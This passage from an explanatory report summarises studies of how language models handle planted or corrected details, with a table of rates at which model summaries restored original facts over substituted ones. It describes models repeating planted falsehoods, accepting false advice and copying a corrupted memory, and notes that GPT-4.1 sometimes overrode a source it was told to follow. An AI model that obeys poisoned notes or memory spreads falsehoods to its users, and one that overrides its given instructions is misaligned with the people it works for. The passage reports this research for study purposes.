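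The researchers replaced details either with a word of similar meaning, chosen with random noise, or with a plausible substitute from another model. The table shows how often the summary restored only the original detail. The percentages for mentioned details are calculated from the published results and exclude cases where the summary contained neither version.

| Model | Noisy replacement, all details | Noisy, mentioned details | Plausible replacement, all details | Plausible, mentioned details |
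|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

The larger model in each family contradicted the text more often, probably because it had learned more facts. Having learned fewer facts may also be why the small models that Sadi and colleagues tested repeated planted falsehoods so readily. Noisy replacements may have looked more like obvious mistakes, so plausible replacements are a better guide to how models treat a believable note.

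The original prompt only asked for a summary. When Li and colleagues told the models to use only the given text, GPT-4.1's rate with noisy replacements fell from 5.9% to below 2.5%, but the model still sometimes overrode a source it had been told to follow. If a model had learned a falsehood just as firmly, the same tendency could make it reject a correct note. That is less likely for Ruiz's birthplace than for a misconception that thousands of web pages repeat.

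The timing of a correction also matters. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model received wrong advice on borderline questions that it had first answered correctly. It ended up with a wrong answer in 27.6% of cases after a bare wrong note and 40.2% after a false argument, compared with 5.2% without advice. Showing the model its earlier correct answer and reasoning reduced the effect of the note by 22 percentage points and that of the argument by 16. But showing it an earlier wrong answer also made it resist corrections. A note about Lima should therefore work better if the model reads it before it says "Lisbon".

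A model that always followed its notes would repeat the false ones, so it also needs a way to check them. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes an example where two versions of a model received the same corrupted memory. The original copied the error, while a version trained to rely selectively on outside guidance checked the archive and replaced the incorrect item. When the memory was corrupted, no attempt that skipped the archive produced a correct answer.
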